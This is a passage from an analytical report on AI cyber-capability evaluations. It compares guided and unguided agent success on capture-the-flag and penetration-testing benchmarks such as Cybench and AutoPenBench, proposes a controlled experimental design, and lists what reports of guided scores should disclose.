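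| Eight models, one attempt | 23 | 22 | 8 | 13 |
| Two models in four scaffolds, best of three | 33 | 35 | 18 | 29 |

Nearly all of the net gain came from tasks where guidance also gave agents extra steps, but the extra steps may not have caused the gain. Agents already solved several of the three-subtask tasks almost every time, which left little room for improvement, and longer tasks may benefit more from being divided into subtasks.

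AutoPenBench also cleared the agent's memory after each subtask, whereas Cybench did not. Zhang and colleagues also ran two models with their whole history in memory instead of the last three rounds. GPT-4o's scores stayed at 12.5% unguided and 17.5% guided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15% unguided and from 15% to 10% guided. Those drops amount to one or two tasks, but neither model's results suggest that a short memory was holding back the guided agents.

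### Latent ability

A guided score may reveal an ability that the model already has and could use with a better scaffold. The best evidence would be the same model later finishing the same task with a better scaffold and no information about the solution.

In the pseudoterminal scaffold, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues used, solved the Cybench task Back to the Past with subtask guidance but not without it. The same version sometimes solved the task without subtasks in the November 2024 tests by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which allowed more steps and tools.

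This reading fits the threat of an agent that works without human help, because whoever releases such an agent could also improve its scaffold, but it is plausible only if the help corrected a general fault. A useful test from METR is whether an attentive person with no expertise in the field or special knowledge of the task could spot and correct the fault in the model's behaviour. Almost anyone could tell an agent that it has run the same scan four times, but telling it which file contains the weakness requires knowing the solution.

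### What an expert could do with the agent

A guided score may instead show what a person who knows the steps could achieve with the agent, which is relevant to the threat from expert attackers. AutoPenBench is the closest example, but its success rate is a poor measure of the danger because the helper knew the weakness in every system and could presumably have broken into all 33 alone. The agent, with help, broke into 21. An expert would use such an agent only if it saved time or let them run more attacks at once.

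To measure this benefit, evaluators would have to give experts the same tasks with and without the agent and record how long they took. None of the guided experiments did this. One helper also cannot represent every attacker. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability, their skill at writing prompts and judging the output, and their computing resources.

### Credit for the evaluator's knowledge

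The model may also get credit for information the evaluator supplied. For example, GPT-4o solved MOTP, another Cybench task, with guidance, although it failed the subtask of identifying the file that contained one of the weaknesses. The next question named the file. Zhang and colleagues add that the task was public before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the questions may also have helped the model recall a published solution.

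A novice could not have written the subtask questions, so a guided score normally overstates what a novice could do with the agent, unless the help is something a novice could copy from a public source, such as a vulnerability description. When assessing the threat from novices, evaluators should limit the help to public information and general encouragement.

One way to find out how much the help contributed is to give it to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does as well as the strong one, the help probably accounts for most of the score. In BountyBench, agents given the full report still had success rates ranging from 32.5% to 67.5%, so their own skill clearly mattered. With the fixed task tree, three very different models finished within seven points of each other, but the tree contained no facts about the target. It mainly stopped the weaker models from repeating the same steps.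 Similar scores are therefore ambiguous unless we know what the help contained.

### Is guided success an upper bound?

Real agents sometimes fail with guidance on tasks they solve without it, so their guided score is not necessarily an upper bound on their unguided score. It would be for an ideal agent, which could ignore help it did not need. In the single-attempt Cybench runs, eight models had 31 unguided successes between them, and in 11 of those cases the same model failed the same task with guidance. In 15 other cases, a model succeeded only with guidance. If guidance made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 15 would occur about 56% of the time.

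Chance accounts for many of the reversals. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of three attempts with two models in four scaffolds, only 5 of 51 unguided successes were missing from the guided results, while 18 successes occurred only with guidance. The four tasks that GPT-4o gained in the pseudoterminal scaffold were among those 18, and it lost none there.

Some reversals, however, are too regular to be luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the Skilift task without guidance in all four scaffolds. With guidance, it solved the task only in the pseudoterminal scaffold and failed all nine attempts across the other three. Its unguided results also seem fairly stable. In the structured bash scaffold, the published lists show that it solved the same seven tasks with one attempt as with the best of three, although its weighted scores differ slightly, which suggests the two sets were not identical.

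Guidance had opposite effects on two other tasks. All eight models solved Dynastic in a single unguided attempt, but only three solved it with guidance. Guidance raised the number of models that solved It Has Begun, the task with its flag hidden in pieces, from one to six. A small average effect can therefore result from large effects that cancel out.

The format of the guided runs may explain some of the losses. A guided agent has only five steps for the final question and cannot carry over unused steps from earlier questions, whereas an unguided agent can use all 15 steps to find the flag. Help can also lead an agent to a harder route, as the vulnerability description apparently did for AutoGPT in CVE-Bench.

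The bound is even weaker when the unguided agent has a larger budget. In the December 2024 tests by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 Cybench tasks without guidance, with ten attempts at each. With guidance, the same model had solved a total of 11 tasks across the four scaffolds, including Unbreakable, which it failed in December. At least three of the 13 were therefore tasks it had never solved with guidance.

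### Does guided success come before unguided success?

A guided score might predict what agents will do later, even if it is not an upper bound on what an agent can do now. Such predictions have had mixed results so far.

| Task or network | Success with help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the Past | By November 2024 | By November 2024 |
| Unbreakable | By November 2024 | None in 50 attempts in December 2024 |
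| Delulu | None in the guided Cybench runs | By November 2024 |
| Permuted | None in the guided Cybench runs | December 2024 |
| OpenAI's two machines | April 2025, with solver code | August 2025 |
| OpenAI's online shop | April 2025, with solver code | November 2025 |

OpenAI's networks offer the best case that guided success can give early warning of unguided success. Unguided success came about four months after success with solver code on one network and about seven months after on the other. On the shop network, a model also finished with only a rough plan about three months before another finished without guidance. But each unguided success came from a newer system, and OpenAI attributes much of the improvement on the shop network to longer runs. On Back to the Past, guided and unguided successes appeared at about the same time, so there was hardly any warning.

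Guided scores clearly underestimated what agents could do on Delulu. No guided agent in any of the four scaffolds solved any of its subtasks, so neither the final score nor the partial credit suggested that an agent could solve the task. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that an agent in the joint institutes' tests solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes without guidance, and Delulu is the only Cybench task with that time. Delulu requires the agent to exploit a compiled program. US AISI's agents had a tool for analysing such programs, while Zhang and colleagues had not given theirs specialised tools such as decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into readable code. Better subtasks would probably not have made up for the missing tools.

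A fair test of whether guided success predicts later unguided success also needs a base rate. UK AISI reports that no model completed its expert-level CTFs before April 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview, tested a year later, succeeded 73% of the time. When unguided agents improve this fast, they will soon solve many of the tasks that agents first solved with guidance, even if guided success predicts nothing. The test should therefore check whether unguided agents solve those tasks sooner than the others.

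Cybench allows only a rough comparison. Guided agents solved three tasks that no unguided agent in the same experiments solved. In December 2024, o1 solved at least one of these, Back to the Past, and failed at least one, Unbreakable. It solved 18 tasks in total. Guided agents had solved only 11, including Unbreakable, so at least eight of o1's 18 (about 28% of the remaining 29 tasks) were ones that no guided agent had solved. o1 probably solved a higher share of the three guided-only tasks, but three tasks are far too few to establish this.

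When an agent solves a task with guidance, that is a good reason to test the next model on it without guidance. Failure with guidance is much weaker evidence that agents are far from solving the task without help, particularly if the agent tested lacks tools that a later agent will have.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out what subtasks add, an evaluator would run the same model on the same tasks under several conditions:

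- Goal only: the agent gets the task description and the final goal.
- Empty prompts: the agent gets a neutral message, such as "continue", whenever a guided agent would receive a new subtask.
- Irrelevant subtasks: the questions come from a different task.
- Shuffled subtasks: the questions are correct but arrive in random order, with the final goal last.
- Ordered subtasks: the questions arrive in the right order, but the answers stay hidden.
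- Ordered subtasks with answers: the agent learns each answer before the next question.

All conditions need the same total limits on steps and tokens, and the same number of attempts at the final question. The agent should have one budget for the whole task, so that it can use any steps it saves on subtasks to find the flag. The memory rule must also stay the same, because if starting a new subtask clears the agent's memory, the guided condition changes both the guidance and the memory.

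The difference between the goal-only and empty-prompt scores would show the effect of interrupting the agent. If the scores were 20% for goal only, 26% for empty prompts and 38% for ordered subtasks, interruptions would account for 6 of the 18 points gained, and the content and order of the subtasks for the other 12. Shuffled subtasks would help to separate the effect of content from that of order. Irrelevant subtasks are a less neutral control than empty prompts because they could mislead the agent as well as interrupt it. If a score rose only when the agent saw the subtask answers, missing facts would explain its earlier failures better than poor planning would.

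The evaluator should repeat all of this in several scaffolds, because an agent whose scaffold doesn't keep track of its plan may benefit from any reminder. Testing a live helper would require another condition, in which a person responds to the agent under the same limits.

Detecting a small effect takes many runs. Suppose guidance truly raises the success rate by five percentage points, with 7.5% of paired runs succeeding only with guidance and 2.5% only without it. An experiment would need about 310 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly eight runs per condition on each of 40 tasks. With one run per condition on each task, only about four pairs would differ in outcome, which is too few to rule out chance.

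Evaluators could save money by running a small pilot and dropping tasks that the model always or never solves. They would have to choose which tasks to drop before the main experiment, because the selection itself could otherwise create an apparent effect. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. For a guided test, the registered plan should include the exact text of the subtasks, so that nobody can improve them after reading the transcripts.

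### Elicitation guidance and safety thresholds

UK AISI's protocol supports several parts of this design. It recommends an appropriate baseline, a specific type of analysis and a pilot study, and warns against data leakage, where information about the test reaches the system beforehand. Subtasks written from the solution leak information deliberately, which makes them useful for diagnosis, but a guided score should not be presented as the result of ordinary elicitation. UK AISI also suggests that elicitation experiments could be a low-cost way to forecast capabilities, citing research that compares the gains from elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Those gains come from methods such as better prompts and tools, so the comparison does not apply to hints about a solution.

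Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. They should normally leave real failures on the second set uncorrected, such as those caused by a missing hint, but they may decide during development to patch a certain type of real failure in both sets. A team that did this for missing hints would be presenting a guided score as the result of elicitation. METR warns in its overview of evaluation resources that treating real failures as spurious may overstate a model's capability.

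The same METR guidelines ask evaluators to declare that their safety margin is large enough to cover what the model could do with more elicitation, scale or time. Evaluators could make better use of guided successes by using them to set this margin, and report the unguided score as the measurement. A model that fails alone but succeeds with one general reminder needs a wider margin than one that fails even with solver code.

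OpenAI's safety framework shows why the definition of a threshold matters. Its High threshold concerns automation, so OpenAI could discount o3 and o4-mini's success when given solver code. Under a threshold based on how much a model helps people, the same result would have to be judged by whether the people in the threat scenario could supply the solver code, and how much they could do without the model.

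### What a report of a guided score should disclose

A guided score needs the unguided score beside it, from the same model, scaffold and total budget. The report should also include:

- the full text of the help, including any answers shown to the agent
- who wrote it, and whether that person knew the solution or had read earlier transcripts
- the limits on steps, tokens, attempts and answers, both per subtask and in total
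- what the agent kept in memory when a new subtask arrived
- the result of every run on every task, including tasks the agent solved only without guidance
- excluded tasks, refusals and technical failures
- the threat the score is meant to represent, and who in that threat could supply the help.

If a person helps during the run, the report should include every message that person sent. A fixed list of subtasks is easier to reproduce than live help. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) lists consistency across models among the main advantages of automated evaluations, which mark responses without a person. A live helper can respond to mistakes, but some of that consistency is lost.

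METR also asks evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why the agent failed. Guided tests need the same check on successful runs, because a transcript can show whether the agent worked out a step or copied it from the next question. METR recommends that another team later try to improve on the result. For a guided score, that team should try to reach the same goal without the subtasks.
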